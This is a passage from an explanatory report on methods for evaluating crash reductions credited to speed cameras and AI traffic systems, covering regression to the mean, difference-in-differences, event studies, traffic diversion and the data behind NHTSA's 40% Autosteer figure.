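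The model also has no term for traffic. Where the vans started in 2016 or later, the five years afterwards include the pandemic, when there was less traffic, so the estimated effect of the cameras includes any resulting fall in crashes.

The estimates show a reduction at 34 of the 49 sites and a statistically significant increase at three. When the team reanalysed those three sites using collisions instead of casualties, the increase remained significant at only one. At Middlecave, near Malton, casualties had risen from none to eight, but all eight came from three collisions.

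The same group had earlier estimated a 20% reduction at 22 sites in North Yorkshire, where the raw fall was 28%. The review also gives 7% as the result of the original Northumbria analysis, after allowing for regression to the mean and trend. The 36% reduction is therefore unusually large, and most of the doubts about it suggest that the true figure is lower.

### Setting aside the years used to choose the site

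Analysts can avoid prediction models by leaving out the years in which bad luck helped a site get chosen. The simplest way is to use the period between choosing a site and treating it as the baseline, since accidents in that period can't affect the choice. Maher cites a study of 906 sites where this gap was at least six months. Accidents after treatment were 43% lower than in the period used to choose the sites, and 23% lower than in the gap.

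Gaps are often short, so the four-period method adds older data. Forster (2013), in *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*, lists the periods:

- the years before the selection period
- the selection period, whose accidents influenced the choice of site
- the gap between selection and installation
- the years with the camera.

The analyst discards the selection period and compares the years after installation with a baseline made up of the years before selection and the gap between selection and installation. According to Finney (2013), in *RAC's speed camera guide*, Dave Finney, an engineer from Slough, developed the method and put it on a website in 2008. The Department for Transport's head of statistics called the basic approach "straightforward and logical".

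Allsop used a version of it for the 551 fixed cameras. The empirical Bayes method would have needed a suitable set of untreated sites, and Allsop (2013), in *Guidance on Use of Speed Camera Transparency Data*, doubted that one could be found. Allsop instead divided the collisions near each camera in each year by the collisions in the whole police or council area, which removes the general trend, and compared this ratio across the periods.

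One Warwickshire camera site had 14 injury collisions in the 12 baseline years (1.17 a year) and 4 in the 6 years with the camera (0.67 a year), a fall of 43%. But collisions in Warwickshire as a whole fell from 2,299 a year to 1,780, so the fall relative to the county was 26%.

Collisions at 24 Warwickshire camera sites fell by 22% (95% interval 10% to 33%). Fatal and serious collisions fell by 32%, but with a wider interval of 3% to 54%. In the years used to select the sites, fatal and serious collisions had been 114% above their level in other years before the cameras, so they would have been expected to fall by about 53% from that peak even without cameras.

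The method depends on knowing which years to discard, and the published data didn't identify them. Allsop first assumed that they were the last three calendar years before the camera was installed. Comments from Maher and others, and records from several areas, suggested that officials usually took longer to act, so the second edition used the first three of the last four years instead. According to Forster, this change lowered the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions across all the areas from 27% to 22%, and the fall in all injury collisions from 15% to 14%. Allsop thought that a small part of the remaining effect could still be regression to the mean.

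### Opposite conclusions from the same method

In 2012 Finney published a report on mobile speed cameras in the Thames Valley, west of London, which concluded that regression to the mean explained all of the fall in deaths and serious injuries. Richard Owen, who had managed operations for the partnership that ran the cameras, said the report had a "clear bias against speed enforcement", according to Road Safety GB's *Leading analyst says speed camera report shows "clear bias"* (2012). Owen had an interest in the cameras, and described Finney as a long-time campaigner against them.

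That report does not conflict with Allsop's results for fixed cameras, since mobile cameras may reduce accidents less. But in June 2014 Finney applied the method to 359 fixed cameras at 212 sites in the Thames Valley and directly contradicted Allsop, according to ITS International's *Independent analysis finds speed cameras do not reduce accidents*. Allsop had estimated that fixed cameras there cut all injury collisions by 16% and fatal or serious ones by 14%. Finney concluded that the reduction in all collisions was smaller or even zero, and that the cameras had increased fatal and serious ones.

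Allsop then reanalysed the Thames Valley data, following Finney's method as closely as the data allowed. According to the RAC Foundation, the estimate for all injury collisions stayed about the same, while the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions shrank from 14% to between 6% and 10%. The change in calculation therefore explains part of the disagreement over serious collisions, but it does not turn the fall into an increase. The rest must come from differences in the data, or from steps that Allsop could not reproduce with yearly counts.

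The method can overestimate or underestimate a camera's effect, which helps explain how two careful users could disagree. If the baseline includes some of the years used to select the site, it is too high and the camera looks more effective than it is. Allsop's first edition had this error.

The oldest years of data can cause the opposite error. If officials chose a site in 2000 but not in 1996, its early record may have been luckier than usual, which makes the baseline too low. Old data also need a longer adjustment for trend, and that adjustment is wrong wherever a road's traffic or danger was growing faster than its region's. These errors are largest for serious collisions, because they are rare and the selection effect on them is so large. For these collisions the method can probably tell a 40% effect from none, but its errors could be as large as a 10% effect.

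Allsop also recommends judging cameras in groups of at least ten, and preferably several tens, rather than one at a time. Many AI pilots cover a single road or a few junctions, so any version of this method could reveal little about them.

### Modelling how sites were chosen

The doubly robust method that Graham and colleagues used on English cameras combines two models. One, a regression, predicts how collisions at a site change, given its characteristics and whether it has a camera. The other estimates the site's propensity score, the probability that a site with those characteristics gets a camera. The researchers weight each site by the inverse of the probability of the treatment it received. A camera site that had a one-in-five chance of getting a camera counts five times, because it stands in for similar sites without one.

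In large samples, the estimated average effect is correct if either model is correct. Graham and colleagues checked this on simulated data with a true effect of 5. When one model was wrong, the combined estimate was between 5.01 and 5.02. When both were wrong, it was 5.36, no better than a regression that ignored the confounder. Using only a badly wrong propensity model gave an average estimate of 277.

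They applied the method to 771 fixed cameras in eight areas of England, with 4,787 randomly chosen road points as potential controls. The characteristics included past collisions, traffic, speed limit, road type and the number of minor junctions. Comparing the camera sites with all the random points gave a 34% fall in collisions. Keeping only the points that resembled camera sites reduced the estimate to 18%. The full method reduced it to 14%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 22%. Most of the correction therefore came from discarding unsuitable controls.

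An unmeasured factor can still bias a doubly robust estimate, because both models use much the same measurements. The researchers had no speed data for most sites and assumed that speeds at camera sites and control sites were similar. If drivers were faster at the camera sites, the collision record there would reflect lasting danger more and luck less than the record at the control sites. Collisions at the control sites would then fall further on their own, and the 14% figure would understate the cameras' effect.

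Choices within the method also matter a great deal. The 2017 preprint *Quantifying the causal effect of speed cameras on road traffic accidents* reported that cameras reduced accidents by "as much as 30%", a figure Road Safety GB repeated to practitioners in *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'* (2017). The 2019 paper used the same 771 cameras and 4,787 points but estimated a reduction half as large.

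Still, for all injury collisions near fixed cameras, the three approaches now give similar answers. Appendix H put the reduction at 17% with the empirical Bayes method, Graham and colleagues at 14%, and Allsop at 13% after dropping 26 Staffordshire cameras whose published collision numbers turned out to be wrong. The studies are not independent, because they overlap in the regions they cover and all use police records. But their errors ought to differ, and each finds a reduction of around 15%. Estimates for fatal and serious collisions vary much more, from a fall of about 22% to Finney's increase.

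### What a vendor or city would have to publish

Each method needs more than a percentage:

| Data | Empirical Bayes | Four-period | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per year at each site, before and after | Yes | Yes, from well before the selection period | Yes |
| Date the system started at each site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Years of records used to choose each site | Useful | Essential | Useful |
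| Traffic, length and type of each site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Untreated places | Enough similar sites to fit a model | Yearly totals for the surrounding area | Many individual sites, with the same data |
| How sites were chosen | To find similar sites | To date the selection period | To model the probability of treatment |

The percentage that Waycare published for Las Vegas comes with no crash counts, so none of the three methods can use it.

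Missing details can block an analysis even when an authority keeps good records. Scotland had a spreadsheet of 429 camera sites, but at 140 of them the baseline period did not come before the camera. According to Maher, 255 of the rest had the traffic figures that the empirical Bayes method needs, but someone would still have had to count the minor junctions at each. In England, the government told authorities in 2011 to publish yearly collisions at every fixed camera, in most cases back to 1990. According to Allsop, only 12 of the 36 responsible bodies had followed the official guidance on what to publish by late 2012. But publication let outsiders check the work, and one of them told Allsop that the Staffordshire numbers were implausibly large.

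Software that chooses sites could make evaluation easier than it was for cameras. Engineers' reasons for picking a site are hard to reconstruct, but a program can log the risk score it gave every site, including those where nobody acted. These scores are close to what the propensity model tries to estimate, although they help only if some high-scoring sites went untreated. If patrols always go to the ten highest-scoring sites, there are no comparable sites without patrols.

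Software that updates its ranking every day creates a different problem for the four-period method, because the selection period never ends. Yesterday's crashes influence today's patrols, so there is no gap between selection and patrol to use as a baseline. An evaluator would have to treat the choice of the whole road or district as the selection, and compare everything inside it, patrolled or not, with its record from before anyone considered it for the system.

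Where police already hold crash data, vendors of road systems or their customers would only need to publish where and when the system was active, what it recommended, and what people did in response. For cameras in lorries and vans, the crash records usually belong to the fleets and their insurers. An outsider would need each fleet's crashes and mileage from before installation. They would also need to know why the fleet bought the system, since a firm that buys after an unusually bad year is likely to improve anyway.

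## Comparison sites, general trends and other measures introduced at the same time

Even after correcting for the choice of sites, an evaluation needs to account for other changes on the roads. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, to about 36,640, according to the national road-safety regulator's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026). They fell in every month and in all ten of the regulator's regions, although Americans drove 0.9% more miles. If a typical state had switched on an AI system at the start of 2025, a before-after comparison would have shown about 7% fewer deaths even if the system did nothing.

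The result also depends on the baseline year. Deaths in 2025 were 15% lower than in 2021, 1% higher than in 2019 and 12% higher than in 2014. A before-and-after comparison therefore strongly favors a vendor whose customers signed up at the 2021 peak.

### Who gets the credit for a trend

Most of the 6.7% fall in US traffic deaths in 2025 looks like a continuation of an earlier trend. Deaths had been falling since the second quarter of 2022, and they fell by 4.3% in 2024. If they had fallen at that rate again, 2025 would have had about 37,570 deaths, and the actual number was 2.5% lower than that. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* credits the government's own policies, including partnerships with police and action against unqualified truck drivers, but even the extra 2.5% has many possible causes.

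Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* set the same 6.7% beside evidence for automatic emergency braking. It also reports that pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11% in the first half of 2025, and that the report with those figures did not directly attribute the fall to any cause. Automatic braking can explain only a small part of the fall. Suppose the feature cuts pedestrian crashes by 27%, an insurance-industry estimate that Axios cites, and the share of cars on the road that have it rises by five percentage points in a year. Pedestrian crashes would then fall by a little over 1% that year.

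The national trend matters less for some of the AI claims. National deaths fell by only 0.9% in 2017 and 1.7% in 2018, around the time of the Las Vegas pilot, so the trend probably explains little of Waycare's 17% reduction. Deaths per mile fell by 18% between 2022 and 2025, much less than the 75% reduction that Samsara reports. In both cases, local changes and the choice of baseline are more serious concerns.

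### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to remove a trend is to subtract the change in a comparison group. Suppose a city puts AI cameras at some junctions, where the average falls from 10 accidents a year to 7. At similar junctions without cameras, it falls from 8 to 7. The difference-in-differences is

(7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −2

So an estimated 9 accidents would have happened without the cameras, which means the cameras cut accidents by 2 in 9, or 22%. A before-after comparison would have given 30%.

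This calculation assumes "parallel trends", meaning that accidents at the two groups of junctions would have changed by the same amount without the cameras. The groups can have different numbers of accidents, as they do here, because only the changes have to match. Analysts can instead assume that the percentage changes would have matched. Accidents at the comparison junctions fell by an eighth, so under this assumption the counterfactual is 8.75 and the reduction is 20%.

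The choice between these two versions matters more when the groups differ in size. When Edinburgh lowered the speed limit on many streets from 30 to 20 mph, collisions on those streets fell from 523 a year to 301, or 42%, according to *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK*. On streets that stayed at 30 mph, they fell from 267 to 175, or 35%. The researchers subtracted one percentage from the other and reported a difference of 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 18. If collisions on the 20 mph streets would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as on the 30 mph streets, there would have been 343 a year, so the lower limit cut them by 12%. If they would otherwise have fallen by the same number, 92 a year, the cut was 30%. The percentage version is more plausible, because the 30 mph streets had about half as many collisions to begin with.

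The parallel trends assumption can easily fail. In 2025, road deaths fell by 22% in Minnesota and rose by 4% in Colorado. If Minnesota had introduced an AI system that year, comparing the state's road deaths with the whole country's would have shown a 16% reduction even if the system had no effect.

### Comparison groups and regression to the mean

A comparison group corrects for regression to the mean only if it regresses by the same amount as the treated group. Among the 1,000 unchanging junctions, the 62 with the worst records fall from an average of 7.25 accidents to 4.6. The other 938 rise from 1.65 to 1.83, because some of them had unusually few accidents by chance in the first period. If an authority gives the 62 a treatment that has no effect and uses the rest as its comparison group, the difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 2.8 accidents per junction, or 38%. The plain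 before-after comparison gives 36%, so adding the comparison group makes the error slightly larger.

If the authority instead treated 31 of the 62 sites, chosen at random, accidents at the other 31 would fall just as far, and the estimate would correctly be about zero. When treated sites aren't chosen at random, analysts can compare them with untreated sites that had the same accident record in the same years. This can overcorrect, as an empirical Bayes model built from safer roads can, if bad luck explains more of the record at the matching sites than at the treated ones.

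Another option is to compare against sites that got the system later, since the same officials chose them, presumably for similar reasons. But if the officials chose sites because of recent accidents, the later sites may have had unusually many accidents by chance during the study, just as accidents at the first sites were falling back to normal. The comparison group would then look too dangerous and the system too effective.

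### Event studies

An event study repeats the difference-in-differences for each month or year before and after a system starts. The analyst takes the gap between treated and comparison sites in each period and subtracts the gap in the last period before the start. The estimates from before the start help check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel.

The table gives three invented cases, in accidents per site.

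| | Three periods before | Two before | One before | One after | Two after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends, and a system that works | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Sites picked after one bad period, and a useless system | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Sites already improving faster than the others, and a useless system | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The first and third cases have the same estimates after the start and differ only in the earlier periods. In the second case, accidents drop at once and then stay level, because luck returns to normal immediately. A fall that deepens over time is therefore unlikely to be regression to the mean, though it could come from diverging trends.

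Comparing the two groups' accident trends before the system started has limits. With few accidents, the estimates are so uncertain that a real difference in trends can go unnoticed. Even groups that moved in parallel for years can diverge in the month the system starts if something else starts at the same time.

### Machine-learning cameras in a Chinese city

*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, *Management Science*, 2025) is the strongest study found of an AI enforcement system. It covers a city of about 13 million people in southern China from 2014 to 2016, when police were installing two kinds of camera. Conventional cameras take pictures when a sensor under the road detects a vehicle running a red light or going the wrong way. Advanced cameras film continuously and use machine learning to recognise about 30 violations, including speeding and driving in the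 wrong lane.

The researchers counted police-reported accidents within 100 metres of 1,564 junctions with traffic lights, for each of 36 months. Of these junctions, 138 got only advanced cameras, and the result for AI cameras comes from this group. Another 765 got only conventional cameras and 87 got both. The comparison group is the other 574 junctions, which had no camera during the study but got one between 2017 and 2021.

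Their event study uses this equation:

log(1 + A) = junction effect + month effect + effects of nearby facilities and rules + β for each month before installation + γ for each month after + error

Here A is the number of accidents at one junction in one month. The junction effect accounts for everything permanent about a junction, such as its layout. The month effect accounts for whatever affected the whole city equally in that month. The γ terms are the estimated effects of the camera. The researchers added 1 to A before taking the logarithm because most junctions had no accidents in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm.

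The estimates show no change in the month of installation, a fall of about 0.10 in each of the next two months and a fall of about 0.3 after a year. The average estimate for the period after installation is −0.083 (standard error 0.016), which the researchers describe as an 8.3% reduction. For conventional cameras, they found no significant change in total accidents (+0.009, standard error 0.029), though accidents caused by the two violations those cameras detect fell.

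A general decline can't explain the result, because accidents in the city as a whole were rising steadily.

#### How the police chose the junctions

Before installation, the junctions with advanced cameras averaged 0.56 accidents a month, against 0.46 at the comparison junctions. This raises the common concern that the police chose junctions that had recently had unusually many accidents. The researchers respond to this concern in two ways.

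First, they interviewed senior police officials, who said that the police had planned camera sites well in advance, sometimes by years, and could not at that time analyse accident data to choose them. Officials gave priority to areas with dense roads or population and to junctions without a camera.

Second, they tested whether past accidents predicted installation. The coefficient for accidents in the same month was 0.516, with a standard error of 0.318. The coefficients for the three previous months were smaller, and none of the four was significant. This is only weak evidence that accidents did not influence installation. The first coefficient implies that one accident without casualties, compared with none, raised the odds of getting a camera by about 43%, with a margin of error from a small decrease to more than a doubling. The test also goes back only three months. If planning took years,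 the accidents that could have influenced it mostly happened before the data begin.

The long delay between choosing a junction and installing its camera is a better defence against regression to the mean, because any bad spell that led to the choice would have ended well before installation. The monthly estimates support this. Over the year before installation they stay between −0.05 and +0.02 and average about −0.02, so accidents in the last month before installation were hardly above normal. The fall in accidents also grew over the following year, whereas regression to the mean would have produced an immediate drop.

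Using junctions that got cameras later for comparison could have created the opposite problem if those junctions had unusually many accidents in 2015 and 2016. Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with every junction that had no camera during the study, including 958 that still had none in 2021, and found similar results.

A more serious worry is that accidents in quieter districts may have followed a different trend from those in the centre. Junctions that got advanced cameras had fewer underground stations, homes and shops nearby than all junctions without cameras. This fits poorly with officials' statement that they gave priority to dense areas, unless those areas already had conventional cameras. The researchers matched junctions on these features, and separately built a weighted mix of comparison junctions with an earlier accident pattern like that of the treated ones. Both checks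 gave similar results, which makes differing trends a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

#### Cameras that start at different times

The average of −0.083 may be biased because the police installed the cameras gradually. The standard calculation sometimes compares junctions that are just getting a camera with junctions that already have one. If the effect of the older cameras is still growing, accidents at those junctions are still falling, and subtracting that fall hides part of the new cameras' effect. The estimate can even have the wrong sign, as *Not a Sip*, a study of drink-driving laws, explains.

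Cheng and colleagues therefore also used a newer method that avoids such comparisons. It gave an estimate of −0.149, with a standard error of 0.044. The larger estimate makes sense because the effect grew over time, and the researchers treat −0.083 as a conservative lower bound.

### Why 8.3% is probably too low

The −0.083 is a change in log(1 + A), which is close to a percentage change only when A is large. Here A averages about half an accident a month, so at least half of the months at the comparison junctions had no accidents. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that such estimates should not be read as percentages, because they depend on the units of measurement. A percentage change from zero is undefined, and the choice of unit determines how much weight a change from zero to a positive number gets in the estimate. When Chen and Roth multiplied the outcomes in published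 economics papers by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, the estimate changed by more than its original size in half of the papers.

The fall in log(1 + A) can be roughly converted into a number of accidents. Preventing the only accident in a month lowers log(1 + A) from log 2 to log 1, a fall of 0.69. Preventing one of two accidents lowers it by 0.41, and the fall is smaller still in months with more accidents. So if the cameras never added accidents anywhere, a fall of 0.083 means at least 0.083 / 0.69 = 0.12 fewer accidents per junction per month. Junctions averaged 0.38 accidents a month after getting an advanced camera, so they would have had about 0.50 without it. That is a reduction of about 24%, roughly three times the published percentage, with a range of about 16% to 30% based on the standard error.

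The researchers also ran a Poisson regression, which estimates the proportional change in the average count and handles zeros without adding 1 to each count. They report similar results but show them only in a graph. A single percentage from that model would be a better headline figure.

Cheng and colleagues report that the cameras reduced deaths by 0.5%, but their coefficient of −0.005 converts to about 0.007 fewer deaths per junction per month. That is more than the average of 0.005 deaths at junctions without cameras. Cameras can't prevent more deaths than would have happened without them, so chance probably produced much of this estimate.

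A 24% reduction would be large, but the evidence for it is limited. The averages before and after installation imply that only about 23% of the data from the 138 junctions, or about eight months per junction, comes from after installation. At 0.38 accidents per junction per month, that is about 430 accidents across all the junctions.

The evidence on conventional cameras is even thinner. By the same arithmetic, only about 2% of the monthly records at the 765 junctions come from before the camera was there, so nearly all the junctions already had a camera when the study began. The finding of no effect rests on the few junctions that gained a camera during the study. It also doesn't contradict the 15% reduction that Graham and colleagues found in England, because the English cameras enforced speed limits and the conventional Chinese ones did not.

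#### The press release

INFORMS, the association that publishes *Management Science*, announced the study with a different number. According to INFORMS's *AI Traffic Enforcement Minimizes Crashes Without Shifting Risk, Study Finds* (2025), citywide deployment could have prevented about 1,190 accidents and 496 injuries or fatalities a year. The 8.3% does not appear. The paper gives the calculation for the accidents:

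0.474 accidents per junction per month × 0.083 × 12 months × 2,522 junctions = 1,190

The 2,522 junctions are all those in the city with traffic lights. Fewer than one in ten had advanced cameras during the study, so the 1,190 is hypothetical. It also depends on the assumption that the cameras would work equally well everywhere, including at the 958 junctions where the police had not installed any camera by 2021.

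By the researchers' figures, the cameras at the 138 junctions prevented about 45 accidents over the whole study. With the conversion above, the figure is at least about 140. Cheng and colleagues put the total benefit of the actual cameras up to the end of 2016 at about $65,500, including avoided harm to people. The press release gives nearly $1 million a year for property damage alone.

Applying the same formula to each kind of injury shows that nearly all of the 496 are minor injuries and fewer than one a year is a death.

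### New York's speed cameras

In December 2025, Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck published a much larger study of ordinary speed cameras, *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* They used difference-in-differences on about 2,000 cameras that New York City installed between 2014 and 2023, with records of 700,000 collisions and 200,000 injuries. They report that the cameras reduced collisions by 5% and injuries by 2.5% "per month on average", and that over seven months collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16%.

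The two sets of figures are consistent if the monthly reductions compound. Seven monthly reductions of 5% give a fall of 30% (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), and seven of 2.5% give a fall of 16%. The 30% is then the reduction in the seventh month, relative to the collisions expected without the camera. The reduction over all seven months is about 18%, because the earlier months had smaller reductions.

But "5% per month" could also mean that collisions in each month were 5% lower than they would have been without the camera. Compounding would then be a mistake, because seven months that each have 5% fewer collisions have 5% fewer in total. The estimated benefit is therefore 5%, 18% or 30%, depending on the reading.

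Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025) describes the result as a reduction of around 30% in the first seven months, within 900 feet of intersections. A reader would naturally take this as the total for the period. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that another study, of more than 1,800 of the city's cameras from 2019 to 2021, found 14% fewer crashes. That is close to the 18%, but the studies cover different periods, and the second includes the pandemic.

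The cameras issued many tickets in their first month and far fewer in the next few months, which suggests that drivers learned where the cameras were and slowed down.

### When several measures start together

The New York study ended in 2023, but people soon used it to explain other numbers. Streetsblog's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025) suggested that the cameras could explain a fall in the city's reported crashes. The researchers themselves are more cautious. Writing for Vital City, they call cameras one part of the explanation for safer streets and list others:

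- In 2024 the city removed parking spaces near almost 300 intersections, so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other.
- From 2024 it began lowering speed limits to 20 mph.
- It built 23 miles of protected bicycle lanes.
- It started charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan, which they credit with 14% fewer crashes in the charging zone and with probably contributing to the record-low number of deaths in 2025.

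Difference-in-differences removes the effect of other measures introduced at the same time only when they change accidents equally in both groups. This is probably true of a citywide advertising campaign but not of a measure aimed at the same streets as the cameras, and cities often aim several measures at the same dangerous streets. From 2019, while New York was expanding its cameras, it cut the speed limit by 5 mph on more than 70 miles of major roads, according to NYC DOT, the city's transport department.

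Suppose a lower speed limit cuts collisions by 12%, as in the percentage version of the Edinburgh comparison. If half of the camera streets got a lower limit at about the same time as the cameras, and none of the comparison streets did, an analyst who ignored the limits would credit the cameras with a 6% reduction even if they had no effect. Evaluators therefore need the dates of every other safety measure at both groups of sites, so that they can adjust for those measures or leave out the affected sites.

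The system being evaluated can also change. New York's cameras originally operated only at certain times. From 2019 the law allowed them in 750 school zones on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and in 2022 the state authorised them to run around the clock, according to the City of New York. An average effect for 2014 to 2023 therefore combines several versions of the programme. Averages for AI products will also combine several versions when vendors update the software every few weeks.

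Officials in the Chinese city said that separate police units handled patrols and camera installation, with little coordination between them. This matters because extra patrols at the same junctions would have looked like an effect of the cameras. The researchers also adjusted for a ban on electric bicycles that took effect during the study.

Cheng and colleagues also counted accidents that the cameras could not affect, a check that AI evaluators could use more often. The cameras can't detect drunk or unlicensed driving, so if accidents from these causes had fallen as much as the others at the camera junctions, something other than the cameras would probably have been responsible. They found no significant change in these accidents, but the check is weak here because there were only about 70 of them at the 138 junctions after installation, an average of 0.06 per junction per month. It would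 have more statistical power in a large fleet. For example, in-cab cameras should have little effect on how often other vehicles hit a parked lorry. If those crashes fell as much as the rest, the fleet had probably changed something else too, such as its routes or the way it records crashes.

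## Changes in traffic and in where the system is used

A comparison group accounts for changes that affect every road alike, but not for changes in traffic that the system itself causes. Drivers may avoid a road with AI cameras to escape fines, or switch to one with adaptive signals to avoid queues. Accident numbers on those roads then change even if nobody drives more safely. Systems installed in vehicles have a related problem, because drivers may use them mostly on roads that are already safer.

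### The amount of traffic

Accidents usually rise less than in proportion to traffic. The prediction model in Maher's Scottish example raises traffic to the power of 0.626, and other models use similar powers. With a power of 0.7, if a camera reduces a road's traffic by 10%, accidents fall by about 7% (0.9^0.7 ≈ 0.93) with no gain in safety.

Dividing accidents by traffic overcorrects for changes in traffic. The road now has 93% of its earlier accidents and 90% of its earlier traffic, so its accident rate per vehicle has risen by 3% and the road looks slightly more dangerous. If traffic instead rises by 20%, accidents rise by about 14% and the rate per vehicle falls by 5%, so an agency with growing traffic can report a falling rate without having done anything. It is better to compare the accidents with the number the formula predicts for the new level of traffic.

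Extra traffic can also hide a benefit. If adaptive signals attract 10% more vehicles, accidents rise by about 7%. Signals that made the junction 7% safer would then appear to have had no effect.

The same formula gives a rough check on Waycare's 17% reduction in Las Vegas. For traffic alone to explain it, Interstate 15 would have had to lose about 23% of its vehicles. A lockdown can cut traffic that much, but parked patrol cars and warning signs probably can't, so diversion is unlikely to account for much of the original reduction.

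### Separating speed from traffic

In *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?*, Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) measured how much of the fall in accidents at British sites came from lower speeds and how much from less traffic. They used before-and-after speed and traffic data for 79 speed cameras and 70 engineering schemes, all on roads with a 30 mph limit.

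One evaluation scaled the empirical Bayes estimate for each site by the national accident trend. It then estimated how much traffic the site would have carried if it had followed the national traffic trend. Multiplying the scaled accident estimate by the ratio of actual to estimated traffic, raised to the power of 0.6, gave the number of accidents to expect at the actual level of traffic. The evaluation attributed any remaining difference from the recorded number to lower speeds and other changes in driving.

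For every 100 injury accidents a year before the cameras, regression to the mean would have reduced the number to roughly 97. The trend would then have raised it to roughly 102, because national totals rose during some of the study periods. Lower traffic brought the expected number down to roughly 96, compared with about 80 accidents that actually happened.

The table shows each part as a percentage of the accidents recorded before the scheme. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

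| Scheme and type of accident | Observed change | Speed | Traffic | Trend | Regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, all injury accidents | −20% | −17% | −6% | +5% | −3% |
| Speed humps and cushions, all injury accidents | −49% | −38% | −6% | +1% | −6% |
| Narrowing, chicanes and speed-activated signs, all injury accidents | −33% | −27% | −2% | +1% | −5% |
| Cameras, fatal and serious accidents | −24% | −6% | −5% | −4% | −10% |
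| Speed humps and cushions, fatal and serious accidents | −57% | −30% | −5% | −5% | −16% |

The speed cameras cut injury accidents by 22%. More than a quarter of that came from drivers going elsewhere, a 6% effect which implies that the camera roads carried about 10% fewer vehicles than expected. For fatal and serious accidents, traffic accounts for nearly half of the cameras' 11% effect. The 95% interval for the part due to speed runs from a 20% fall to a 10% rise, so these data don't show that slower driving at the cameras prevented any of these accidents.

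The split between traffic and speed depends on two assumptions. Mountain and colleagues attributed every local change in traffic to the scheme, because they knew of no other cause at any of the sites. They also assumed that accidents vary with traffic raised to the power of 0.6, a figure that comes from comparing busy roads with quiet ones rather than from observing roads that lost traffic. If accidents were proportional to traffic, the part due to traffic at the cameras would be about 10% and the part due to speed about 12%.

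Their earlier study of 62 fixed cameras gave a similar split, with 19% from speed and 5% from diversion. This only weakly confirms the later result, because the 62 fixed cameras in the later study are probably the same ones.

Changes in traffic can matter much more than this. Mountain and colleagues cite a study of speed humps in 20 mph zones in which accidents fell by 60% and traffic by 27%. If accidents vary with traffic to the power 0.6, the drop in traffic alone would have cut accidents by about 17%. Whether that part of the reduction is a benefit depends on how accidents changed on the roads the drivers used instead.

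### The mix of miles

A driver-assistance system can look safe because of where people switch it on. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on streets, and do 30% of their driving on motorways. Their overall rate is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

Now suppose a system has exactly the same risk as a human on each kind of road, but does 90% of its driving on motorways. Its rate is

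0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

The system looks 58% safer, although it would not prevent a single crash.

To correct for this, the evaluator calculates the human crash rate for the system's own mix of miles. Humans who drove 90% of their miles on motorways would also crash 1.3 times per million miles, so the difference disappears. In general, if the system drove m₁, m₂, m₃, … million miles on each type of road, and humans crash h₁, h₂, h₃, … times per million miles there, humans would be expected to crash m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + m₃h₃ + … times over the same miles. The evaluator compares the system's crashes with this sum.

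This calculation needs human crash rates for each type of road. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, used police and mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to estimate separate rates for freeways and surface streets. Earlier benchmarks had covered only surface streets.

A change in the mix of roads can also affect a fleet's comparison with its own past, for example when a haulage firm wins more long-distance work. At the rates above, though, a fleet would have to switch from driving only on streets to driving only on motorways for this change alone to produce the 75% fall in crash rates that Samsara reports. Road mix may explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it.

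### The 40% claimed for Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when the car, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The US regulator investigated, found no defect and closed the case in January 2017.

In the closing report, NHTSA (2017) also compared how often airbags deployed before and after Tesla installed Autosteer on cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years, and stated that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40%. The report gave no counts of crashes or miles. NHTSA noted in a footnote that the rates covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeated the figure on Twitter the same day, and Tesla cited it again after another driver died in California in March 2018.

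According to Insurance Journal (2018), the regulator said in May 2018 that its calculation was a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The regulator had made the calculation to find out whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, sued for the underlying data and received them in November 2018. Its paper *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows where the 40% came from. The regulator had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles to 0.81.

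To divide a car's mileage into miles before and after installation, an analyst needs the odometer reading at installation. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing.

| Readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles counted after |
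|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

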